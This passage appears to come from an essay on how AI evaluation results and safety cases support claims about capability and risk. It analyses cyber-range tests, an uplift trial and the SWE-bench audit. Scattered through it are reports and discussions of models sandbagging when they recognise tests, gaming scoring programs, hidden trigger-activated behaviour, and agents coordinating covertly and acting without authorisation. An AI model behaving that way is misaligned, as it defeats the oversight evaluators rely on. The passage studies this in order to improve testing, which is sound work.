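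The switch doesn't have to involve deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a driverless car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows all the time. His result applies to AI models that have such a switch, and doesn't show that any real model does. If testers choose their inputs in response to earlier answers instead of drawing them at random, the minimum error he can prove is much smaller, because it depends on ε rather than δ. He gets a stronger result for such testers only by assuming that the trigger is as hard to find as the key to a good cipher.

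Still, the formula shows that assessing the risk after release requires knowing how the inputs will differ from those in the test. The test transcripts don't contain this information, but a description of the deployment might, and developers normally include one in a safety case.

### From a risk to a score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers who cite evaluations as evidence of safety are already relying on an implicit argument. They provide a template for writing out one such argument, an inability argument about cyberattacks, with all its assumptions.

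The template's top-level claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides this into a claim about conventional attacks, which people understand well enough to list and test for, and a claim about novel attacks, which nobody can foresee. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the system offline quickly.

For conventional attacks, the developer describes several risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, the system might help somebody without technical training find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer starts with the risk models that demand the least skill, assuming that a system that can't help with these probably can't help with harder ones.

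Each risk model leads to proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player exploits a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of text. The developer then sets a pass mark, ideally by having people with different levels of skill try the tasks, and runs the evaluation. Each step from a broad claim to a narrower one depends on a further claim. The tasks must predict real skill, the pass mark must separate one level of attacker from the next, and the evaluators must elicit enough of the system's ability.

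Some features of the template support the case-dependent reading. We can't tell from a score of 30% on the exercises how much the system helps a novice until we know how a novice and a trained apprentice would score without it. How much elicitation is enough also depends on the risk model. Goemans and colleagues say that limited effort may be enough when the attackers are unsophisticated, but that evaluators have to try much harder to stand in for a government, which may have private data for fine-tuning. So the same test record could be good evidence that amateurs couldn't use the system to cause harm but poor evidence that a state couldn't, and we can't tell which case applies by reading the transcripts.

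The claim at the bottom of the template, however, is only that the system did not score above the chosen baseline in the evaluation. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that this claim follows deductively from the recorded result, so one can set its probability to 1. (Goemans and colleagues also ask for an independent review, in case the evaluators ran the test incorrectly.) The doubts about proxies and elicitation arise only when someone uses this claim to support the one above it. Anyone who holds the independent reading would say that the bottom claim is already knowledge about the AI model.

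### The 60 attempts in numbers

We can work out how much the assumptions matter with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Call the AI model dangerous if it could break into a company's network without human help, and harmless if it could not. The rule is

P(dangerous | 60 failures) = P(60 failures | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(60 failures)

where the vertical bar means "given". The numbers that follow are invented. Before the test, the probability that the AI model is dangerous is 20%. A harmless AI model would fail all 60 attempts with probability 0.95, since it might occasionally get through the replica by luck or because the replica is too easy.

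Suppose first that the testers elicited the model's abilities well, so that a dangerous model would fail all 60 attempts with probability only 0.05. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous, and 10 of those would fail every attempt. Of the 800 harmless models, 760 would also fail every attempt. So 10 of the 770 models that failed every attempt, or about 1.3%, would be dangerous.

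Now suppose elicitation was weak, so that a dangerous AI model would fail all 60 attempts with probability 0.6. Then 120 of the 200 dangerous models would fail every attempt, along with the same 760 harmless ones. A model that fails every attempt would therefore have a 120 in 880 chance of being dangerous, or about 13.6%. That is ten times the earlier probability, even though the transcripts are the same.

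| Assumption about the test | Chance that a dangerous AI model fails all 60 | Likelihood ratio in favour of "harmless" | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough elicitation | 0.05 | 19 | 1.3% |
| Weak elicitation | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.6% |
| A dangerous AI model recognises the test and nearly always fails on purpose | 0.95 | 1 | 20% |

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally probable either way, so it doesn't change the probability that the claim is true. The result from the AI model that recognises test questions has a ratio of 1.

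Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend judging evidence by comparing how probable it is under a claim and under the claim's negation. They trace the idea to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who used it as codebreakers during the Second World War. People who write safety cases can easily forget to consider the negation because they are looking for support. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that judges whether other software has passed its tests. Its makers checked it thoroughly against the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed since then, the program might have done just as well in that check even if it can't judge the new version, so the evidence may be worth nothing.

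Running the test more often doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the 0.6 in the table includes a 58% chance that the testers' prompts would never bring out a dangerous AI model's ability, however many times they tried. If thousands more attempts with the same prompts all failed, the probability of danger would fall only from 13.6% to about 13.2%, assuming the figure for harmless models stayed at 0.95. The testers would learn much more by changing the prompts or fine-tuning the model. Barrett and colleagues say more generally that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given only the first piece, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the same concern in a safety case for a company called RobotCorp. One doubt it lists is that two of the claims support each other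 less than they seem to, because they rest on the same method of proxy evaluation.

Taking numbers like these too seriously would be a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting figures on such probabilities, and prefer to rate each one as low, medium or high. Barrett and colleagues mention interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases, and only one of the 19 had a good opinion of numerical methods. They also found that small doubts add up quickly. In a fragment of a cyber safety case with only seven parts, all of which had to be true, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. The best row in the table gives 98.7% confidence that the AI model is harmless, and seven independent parts at that level would give only about 91% overall.

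The calculation partly supports the case-dependent reading, because we couldn't get from 60 failures to a probability of danger without an assumption about elicitation. But that assumption is about the test, and it doesn't change with the reader's other views. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance of danger would end up at 5% in the first row, rather than 1.3%, but would use the same likelihood ratio of 19.

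### Can a result count against the case that explains it?

If results have meaning only through a safety case, it is hard to see how they could ever refute it. Suppose the AI model had fetched the file on its thirtieth attempt. The developer could rewrite the safety case to say that real networks are much harder to get into than the replica, so success on the replica means very little. Outsiders would have no grounds to object, because on this view the safety case determines what the result means.

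The view that evaluation results get all their meaning from the safety case is a problem for anyone who thinks safety cases produce knowledge. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that they do, but that this knowledge is fallible. On their account, "this system is acceptably safe" describes how things are, and it may be false even if the developer had good reasons for believing it. They separate this claim from the value judgement about how safe is safe enough, which people make when they set the requirements. Their example is a system that predicts when hospital patients are ready to come off a ventilator. The claim that it is safe may be true in a hospital where staff have been trained but false in another. If safety claims can be false in this way, we need some way to find out, and a result that gets all its meaning from the safety case seems unlikely to provide one.

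A similar difficulty arises when two people disagree. Suppose a critic argues that the assistant is not safe to release because the testers hardly tried to elicit its abilities. The critic and the developer both cite the 60 failures. If the failures mean something different in each argument, they aren't really discussing the same evidence.

Defenders of the case-dependent reading can answer that, in a good safety case, the developer states in advance what would count against it. The developer might write before the test that a single successful intrusion would defeat the claim of inability, so that rewriting the safety case afterwards would be an obvious retreat. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, including the reasons for dismissing it and the assumptions behind those reasons, so that reviewers know when to reopen the question if circumstances change. Authors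 do sometimes act on such doubts. In the RobotCorp example, they withdrew a step of the argument that treated two kinds of oversight as equivalent, because they had no evidence for it.

Philosophers of science have discussed this kind of circularity in the debate about theory-laden observation. A result can refute a theory even when it depends on that theory. In *Perception and Observation Unladened*, Votsis describes an example from Franklin and colleagues (1989). Astronomers use the special theory of relativity to calculate how fast quasars, which are very bright and distant objects, move across the sky. The theory says that nothing travels faster than light, yet the calculation could in principle give a higher speed and so refute the theory. Similarly, a developer can take the definition of a successful intrusion from the safety case without knowing whether the AI model will manage one.

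I think this answers the charge of circularity as far as it concerns the scoring of a test.

Listing a safety case's defeaters in advance doesn't help with the ones nobody thought of. It also partly supports the view that evaluation results have meaning outside the safety case, because people have to be able to recognise a defeater, such as a successful intrusion, without first deciding whether the safety case is right.

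Testers can also check the supporting assumptions separately. For elicitation, they could take several AI models already known to be able to break into company networks and give each the same 60 attempts, with the same prompts and tools. If nearly all of them succeed at least once, the figure of 0.05 is plausible. If more than half fail all 60 attempts, something like 0.6 is closer. This test assumes nothing about whether the new model is safe, and a developer who wanted to explain away an awkward result would have to explain these results away too. The check's reliability depends on how closely the known models resemble the new one, which is a further assumption, but people can investigate that as well.

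The developer and the critic both accept that the AI model failed 60 times. The developer thinks a dangerous AI model would have done so with probability 0.05, and the critic thinks 0.6, so they know what they disagree about and how they might settle it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this sort of exchange. They suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. In the RobotCorp example, a single doubt also affects different kinds of argument differently. The possibility that the AI model recognises when it is being evaluated is a serious problem for the inability argument, but doesn't apply to the control argument.

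Bloomfield and Rushby also show how to keep the shared part separate. They start with a safety case that goes directly from a test report to a claim about a system's reliability, then split this into one step that extracts the facts from the report and another that draws the inference. At first, the extracted fact is that the system passed a certain number of tests. Almost any system will eventually do that if nobody counts the failures along the way, so they change it to say that the system passed that many tests in a row and had no other failures. The safety case helped them see which fact they needed, but they still have to check the test records to find out whether there were any other failures.

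### What is left of the view

Each of these replies works only if people can describe what happened in a test before they accept the argument that uses it, so the replies contradict the claim that a result has no meaning until a safety case supplies one. Something like Barnett and Thiergart's rule still holds. Nobody should go from a test result to a conclusion about danger without stating and defending the assumptions in between. This applies to critics too, because anyone who cites a success on the replica as proof that the AI model can break into real companies is relying on an assumption about the replica.

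How much of this people have to write down depends partly on the reader. Kaas and Habli borrow the term "warrant" from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin for a statement that justifies the step from data to a claim. A developer who tells a colleague on the same project that their ventilator system has a high accuracy score may not need to give a warrant, but a doctor who will use the system may need to hear what the score measures and how it relates to safety. Likewise, a researcher who elicits capabilities for a living could probably learn a lot from the logs of the 60 attempts, while an official deciding about the release would need the argument spelled out.

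A safety case is a sensible place to state the assumptions behind a result, but developers don't always do so there. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework only 50% for how clearly it sets out its assumptions. The framework says that safety cases require many assumptions, but refers readers to other work instead of stating them. A reader would be better able to interpret results from a test report that described the elicitation properly than from a safety case that left its assumptions out in this way.

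The case-dependent reading is strongest when the conclusion is that a system is safe to release. A test report can include evidence for an assumption about elicitation, and perhaps for one about how well a replica represents real networks. It can't show that the developer has considered every serious way the system could cause harm, because that is a claim about all the tests together, including the ones nobody thought to run. Someone has to make that argument for the whole system and for a particular release, which means writing most of a safety case.

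## What can a result show without a safety case?

An AI model that completes a task has shown that it can do that task under the test conditions. This is clear without a safety case, and a later safety case can't change it. Failures are harder to interpret because a model can fail for many reasons other than inability.

### Three successes in ten attempts

AISI has built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer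 version had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

The three successes show that the first version can complete this simulated attack with the tools, instructions and computing budget that AISI gave it. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and for the newer version from about 26% to 88%. The two counts also don't clearly show that the newer version is better at this attack. If both versions succeeded 45% of the time, chance alone would make their counts differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. AISI had other grounds for calling the newer version stronger, since it also completed a second simulated network that the earlier one could not.

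We need further assumptions to draw conclusions about real attacks from the simulation. The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked defensive software that real companies often use, and the AI model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Even the claim about weakly defended networks assumes that the simulation resembles them in relevant ways. AISI explained all this in a blog post alongside the result, and readers could follow the reasoning without first deciding whether Anthropic should release the model.

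A success counts as evidence of capability only if somebody has checked how the AI model achieved it, because a model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, and its score then overstates what it can do. AISI says that its staff read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, used an AI tool to search the logs of its past evaluations and found several cases in which a model had come across the solution or gamed the scoring. People then confirmed each case. Both organisations were checking whether the recorded successes were real, which doesn't depend on a safety case.

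Whether a system "can" do something also depends on how capability is defined. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Three successes in ten is hardly reliable, so on that account the first version of Mythos Preview may not have had the capability. But an attacker who can try again doesn't need reliability. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of including at least one success. A test report can avoid the dispute by giving the number of successes and attempts. Those numbers still don't show when the system would attempt such a thing without being asked, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out about demonstrations of ability in general.

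### What 60 failures rule out

The 60 failures in the invented network test don't show that the AI model's success rate on the replica is zero, but they do limit it to about 4.9%, as mentioned earlier. To derive that figure, let p be the probability that the AI model succeeds in a single attempt. It then fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent it fails all 60 with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

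(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The bound's 95% confidence level is different from the probability that the rate is below 4.9%, which also depends on what people believed before the test, as in the earlier Bayesian calculation. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the bound, in this case 5%.

Testers can use the same equation to work out how many failures in a row they would need for a tighter bound. They would need 299 for a bound of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the equation as a stopping rule, and warns against taking an estimate of zero as proof that the rate is zero.

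A bound of 4.9% is not very reassuring if users can keep trying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that people often send a released AI model many orders of magnitude more queries than the testers did, so tests can miss behaviors that become likely after release. If the true success rate were 0.1%, there would be a 94% chance that all 60 test attempts would fail, but 10,000 attempts after release would produce about ten successes.

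### Three assumptions behind the bound

The calculation assumes that the attempts were independent. Suppose that the testers wrote only six prompts and used each one ten times. A bad prompt is likely to fail every time, so ten failures with the same prompt are weaker evidence than ten failures with different ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of attempts per prompt, and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Using the corrected number in the formula for the bound gives only a rough guide, as Kaur says, but it shows how much the bound can change.

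| Outcomes of attempts with the same prompt | Independent attempts that the 60 are worth | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 60 | 4.9% |
| Slightly alike (ρ = 0.1) | about 32 | about 9% |
| Always the same (ρ = 1) | 6 | about 39% |

Readers also need to know what the testers counted as one attempt. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an AI model from 2023. Of 328 test prompts, 4 led to a response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. We can therefore estimate how many prompts can lead to a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

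The second assumption is that the tasks people care about come from the same distribution as the tasks in the test. The 4.9% applies to this replica, or at most to networks that could have been drawn from the same pool. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm after release unless something links the test inputs to what users will send. The reason is much the same as in Srivastava's example of the hidden switch. But people can investigate that link. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

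Some problems may not show up until release, however well testers sample. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) relying on out-of-date information, which people may notice only in real use.

The third assumption is that the AI model's later users will elicit its abilities no better than the testers did. The bound applies to the model with the prompts, tools and computing budget used in the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. AISI's work shows that the effect can be large. In one set of cyber tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text they process) per task so that it can compare them over time, though it says this understates what they can do. Its tests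 on simulated networks allow up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that a still larger budget would bring more successes. AISI includes such limits when it states a result. For example, it says that a model would succeed 80% of the time in AISI's setup, within the token limit, on tasks similar to those in the test. This is close to what someone who holds the independent reading would want, and AISI didn't need a safety case to write it.

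### Why the bound doesn't limit what the AI model can do

Even if all three assumptions are true, the AI model might still be able to break into the replica. The 4.9% is an upper limit on how often it succeeds with the testers' methods, whereas a limit on its ability would have to hold for every method. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish such a limit, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything an AI model can do.

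They also raise a problem with splitting a dangerous task into parts and testing each part. A system that narrowly fails at every part looks safe. But AI models can pick up skills from material in the prompt, without further training, and this one might learn what it is missing that way. Testers would then have 60 failures on each part and still not know how close the system was to doing the whole task.

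*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst possible. Neither work gives a reason to assume that a hidden ability exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that gaps in testing leave people uncertain but don't prove that anything dangerous is there. A critic who cites the 60 failures as a sign of concealed skill would need evidence of the concealment.

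Successes and failures differ most as evidence when the question is whether an AI model can do something at all. When the question is how often it does it under fixed conditions, failures can be very informative. Suppose two testers agree about the setup and only want to know whether the success rate on the replica is 10% or 5%. Sixty failures in 60 attempts are about 26 times as probable at 5% as at 10%, so the testers should settle on 5%. A single success in 60 attempts would also favour 5%, because they would expect three successes at that rate and six at 10%. Kaur derives a general version of this and shows that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one harmful response. In Kaur's example, with 520 prompts and possible harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, both results favour the lower rate, so they differ only in how strongly they support it.

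Kaur agrees that a clean result is nearly worthless as evidence that no elicitation could make the AI model produce the harm. But a harmful response that the testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model can produce it. If their method would produce a false alarm only 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 100.

Testers' failure to elicit harm from an AI model is more informative when they use better methods. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails once, that failure is nine times as probable for the acceptable model. If testers instead used a fixed list of prompts that triggered harm 0.1% of the time in the dangerous model and 0.05% of the time in the acceptable one, they would need about 4,400 prompts, with no harm from any of them, to get equally strong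 evidence. If a campaign succeeded 90% of the time against dangerous models but 85% of the time against acceptable ones, five failures would be weaker evidence than one failure of the better campaign. These figures are invented, but testers can estimate a campaign's success rate against dangerous models by running it on a model that they already know has the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed against them.

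That check may not work for an AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a system might notice that testers are looking for hacking skills and perform badly on purpose, a behaviour known as sandbagging. If the reference model tries its best and the new one doesn't, testers learn little about the new model from their success with the reference model. Some researchers propose fine-tuning an AI model to make it show its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where humans can supply examples of good performance, such as known security flaws, but not for skills humans lack, since there would be no examples to train on.

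Underperformance is much less of a problem when interpreting successes. An AI model can hide an ability by failing, but completing the 32 steps shows that it has the ability, provided that the testers have ruled out cheating. When a model fails, the testers can at most draw a conclusion about people like themselves. They might say that users with no more skill, access or computing power than the testers, making similar attempts on similar networks, would succeed less than 5% of the time. This could be quite useful for addressing worries about human misuse, but much less so for a system that acts on its own.

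AISI's second simulated network shows the risk of reading a failure too broadly. It mainly tests attacks on systems that control physical equipment, and Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version completed the full network in 3 of 10 attempts in May. The April result was accurate for the version AISI tested, but anyone who took it as a limit for the next version would have been wrong within weeks.

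### A trial with laboratory novices

The same question comes up when people perform the task with an AI model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together stood in for the process of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

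The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that the AI models made people worse. It is also weak evidence that they made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI help cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

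Other measures suggested a modest benefit. On one of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI help and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further into the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

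The novices in this trial had four hours of training in how to use AI models from mid-2025. The models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, and a very large effect on a typical task is unlikely. Extending these findings to later systems would require several further assumptions.

- Later AI models would have to make many of the same mistakes. The 2025 models often gave wrong information in one of the core tasks, and participants who relied on it got no further ahead.
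- Users would have to be about as bad at getting help from them. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.
- Nobody could have added much to the AI models. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems that specialise in biology, and tools that automate laboratory work.
- For a claim about attackers, the participants would also have to resemble them. They were mostly undergraduates, and the trial spared them the work of setting up a laboratory or obtaining materials.

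Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A developer who cited the trial to justify releasing a new AI model would have to defend these assumptions, probably in a safety case. But even if the assumptions were false, the finding about 2025 would still be true.

The trial is also relevant to the worry that developers could reinterpret a result after seeing it. Hong and colleagues publicly registered the main outcome before the participants started, and they registered their analysis plan before they knew which group each participant was in. They lowered one threshold for success after the trial ended, but they still didn't know which group each sample came from. A safety case that lists its defeaters in advance gives similar protection, but medical researchers have relied on registration for years without writing safety cases.

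### Findings that nobody was looking for

Evaluations sometimes reveal behaviour that no claim addressed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate and coordinated with one another during a test of cyber capability in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. AISI was also surprised to find that some agents had acted in ways nobody had authorised during an exercise intended to compare two simulated networks, using seven AI models and 122 runs.

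Someone who holds the case-dependent reading could say that such findings matter because they are defeaters. If a safety case for either test had assumed that the agents would stay isolated, that assumption would have been false, which is a good reason for developers to read these reports. But METR's staff could establish what the agents had done without finding a safety case that the behaviour contradicted, much as Hacking said experimenters can discover an effect before they have a theory of it.

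The testers found out about the behaviour because they had kept more than the scores. Suppes said that models of data leave out any feature without a counterpart in the theory. If testers likewise designed their records around a single safety case about hacking skill, they might save whether each agent succeeded and throw away its messages. Testers can use a safety case to decide what they must record, but it would be unwise to delete other data just because the safety case doesn't need it.

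### When the test itself is wrong

One objection is that even successes need interpretation, because somebody has to decide that passing a test amounts to doing the task. OpenAI found an example when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. The AI model gets a description of a software fault and has to write a fix, which automatic tests then check. OpenAI had created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removing the faulty ones. The industry then used it for a year and a half as a standard measure of programming skill.

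OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one case, a correct fix would fail unless it used a particular function name. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

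The 59.4% applies only to problems that an AI model had struggled with, not to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. An AI model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. So faults in the test caused some of the remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified.

The successes were also in doubt, because the benchmark's tasks come from public software projects, and developers train AI models on public code. OpenAI used another AI model to test three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Its reasoning on one of them included a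 detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the description left out.

Each recorded pass still shows that the AI model wrote code that passed those tests. But the model may not have worked out the fix itself, and the pass is poor evidence of how it would handle a new fault that nobody had discussed online. After the audit, the results support a narrower claim than most readers wanted, and readers could not have known how much narrower from the scores alone.

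OpenAI corrected its interpretation using ordinary experimental methods. Engineers read the tests and compared them with the problem descriptions, and the company tried to find out what the AI models had seen in training. None of this depended on a claim that any system was safe. Outsiders could also look for faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page after its own review.

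The benchmark did have some connection to safety. OpenAI says it tracks this kind of programming ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A defender of the case-dependent reading could argue that someone writing a safety case would have asked sooner whether the benchmark's tests were valid. They may be right, since the template by Goemans and colleagues requires developers to defend that assumption. But OpenAI says a measurement question prompted the audit. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the AI models or from the problems. A safety case might have prompted someone to ask earlier, but they would still have had to read the tests to get the answer.

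## Can results rest on a theory of behaviour instead of a safety case?

OpenAI's engineers could check SWE-bench Verified without a safety case, but they needed a view of what it was supposed to measure, which was the ability to fix software faults. This suggests a position between the two readings, in which a result may need a theory before it means much, but the theory can be about how AI models behave. People could then use that theory in several safety cases or in none.

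In the invented network test, the theory might be that AI models that can't get through a well-built replica, even after serious elicitation, also can't get through real networks with the same kinds of defences. Like the theory of fine-tuning tests, it could serve both developers and researchers, and if it proved false, they would all have to withdraw the conclusions that relied on it.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

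Psychologists and examiners worked on this problem long before anyone tested language models. Messick and Kane thought that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation or use of test scores, so it is a mistake to ask whether a test is valid without saying what for. A written driving test, for example, may show whether someone knows the road signs but tell us little about whether they can drive on ice.

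Kane divides validation into two arguments. The first sets out the steps from the score to the conclusion and the assumptions behind each step. The second examines the evidence for those assumptions, and a more ambitious conclusion needs more of it. For Messick, evidence includes the content of the test, how people arrive at their answers, how the scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using the scores.

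This seems to favour the case-dependent reading, since releasing a system is a use of its scores, and Kane's two arguments look a lot like a safety case. But people can interpret a score without using it for a decision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* argues that a valid interpretation doesn't justify a decision by itself, and that someone can reject the decision without rejecting the interpretation.

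### ImageNet in four steps

Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, who wrote *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt Kane's approach to AI benchmarks. They write the general pattern as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of AI models F, A is the set of assumptions, and I is the inference that the two together support. Their main example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which AI models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Researchers cut the reported error rate from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many took this as progress in image classification generally. Freiesleben and Zezulka use four steps to work out whether that was justified.

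1. **Define the inference.** Error rates on ImageNet reflect error rates on image classification in general.
2. **State the conditions under which it holds.** The test images must be a large enough random sample, and independent of the AI models. Performance must be similar on other sets of images. The classes, labels and scoring rule must capture what people mean by classifying an image.
3. **Gather evidence for and against the conditions.** When researchers rebuilt the dataset by the original method, AI models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking also held up almost perfectly on other image-classification tasks. The labels were a weaker point, because about a fifth of the images had several plausible labels and ImageNet allowed only one.
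4. **Narrow the inference to fit the evidence.** The absolute error rates don't carry over reliably to other images, but the rankings mostly do.

So a better ImageNet score is good evidence that one AI model classifies images better than another, but it is a poor guide to how often either will be wrong outside that benchmark. None of the evidence for this came from an argument about safety, yet it would matter to anyone writing a safety case for a system that recognises images, because it is a reason not to cite 3.57% as the system's error rate.

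The replica network might likewise rank AI models correctly by intrusion skill even if their success rates on it are quite different from those on real networks. That would fit Parker's view that a tool can be adequate for one purpose and not for another.

### What "reasoning" means

Kane's approach works best when people agree about what they are trying to measure. Most readers know what it means to misclassify a photograph, but they are less likely to agree about what it means for an AI model to reason. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Kane and Messick give researchers too little help with this because they concentrate on what people may infer from a score.

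One of two alternatives Freiesleben considers is the psychologist Denny Borsboom's view that a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models. It isn't clear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and researchers who study models' inner workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition.

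He prefers the account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. On their view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of testable relations among constructs and observations. In a leading theory of human cognitive abilities, for instance, reasoning covers narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should have no relation to emotional intelligence.

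A researcher who follows this account draws up the network before building any tests. She then makes a benchmark for each narrow task, combines the results into a reasoning score, and checks whether the scores of many AI models are related as the network predicts. If they are, she has some justification for using the word "reasoning". If they aren't, the benchmarks or the network could be at fault, which is Duhem's problem again. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine-learning researchers have only begun to develop rigorous ways to validate them.

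Psychologists developed this network for humans, and it may not fit AI models. Freiesleben would start with it anyway, since readers will assume "reasoning" means the same thing for a model as for a person. The evidence so far is mixed. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a study of 591 AI models and 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people do, but the researchers couldn't interpret the narrower groupings of abilities. In a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among AI models from 2023 and 2024. That share fell to 64% once models that reason at length before answering appeared.

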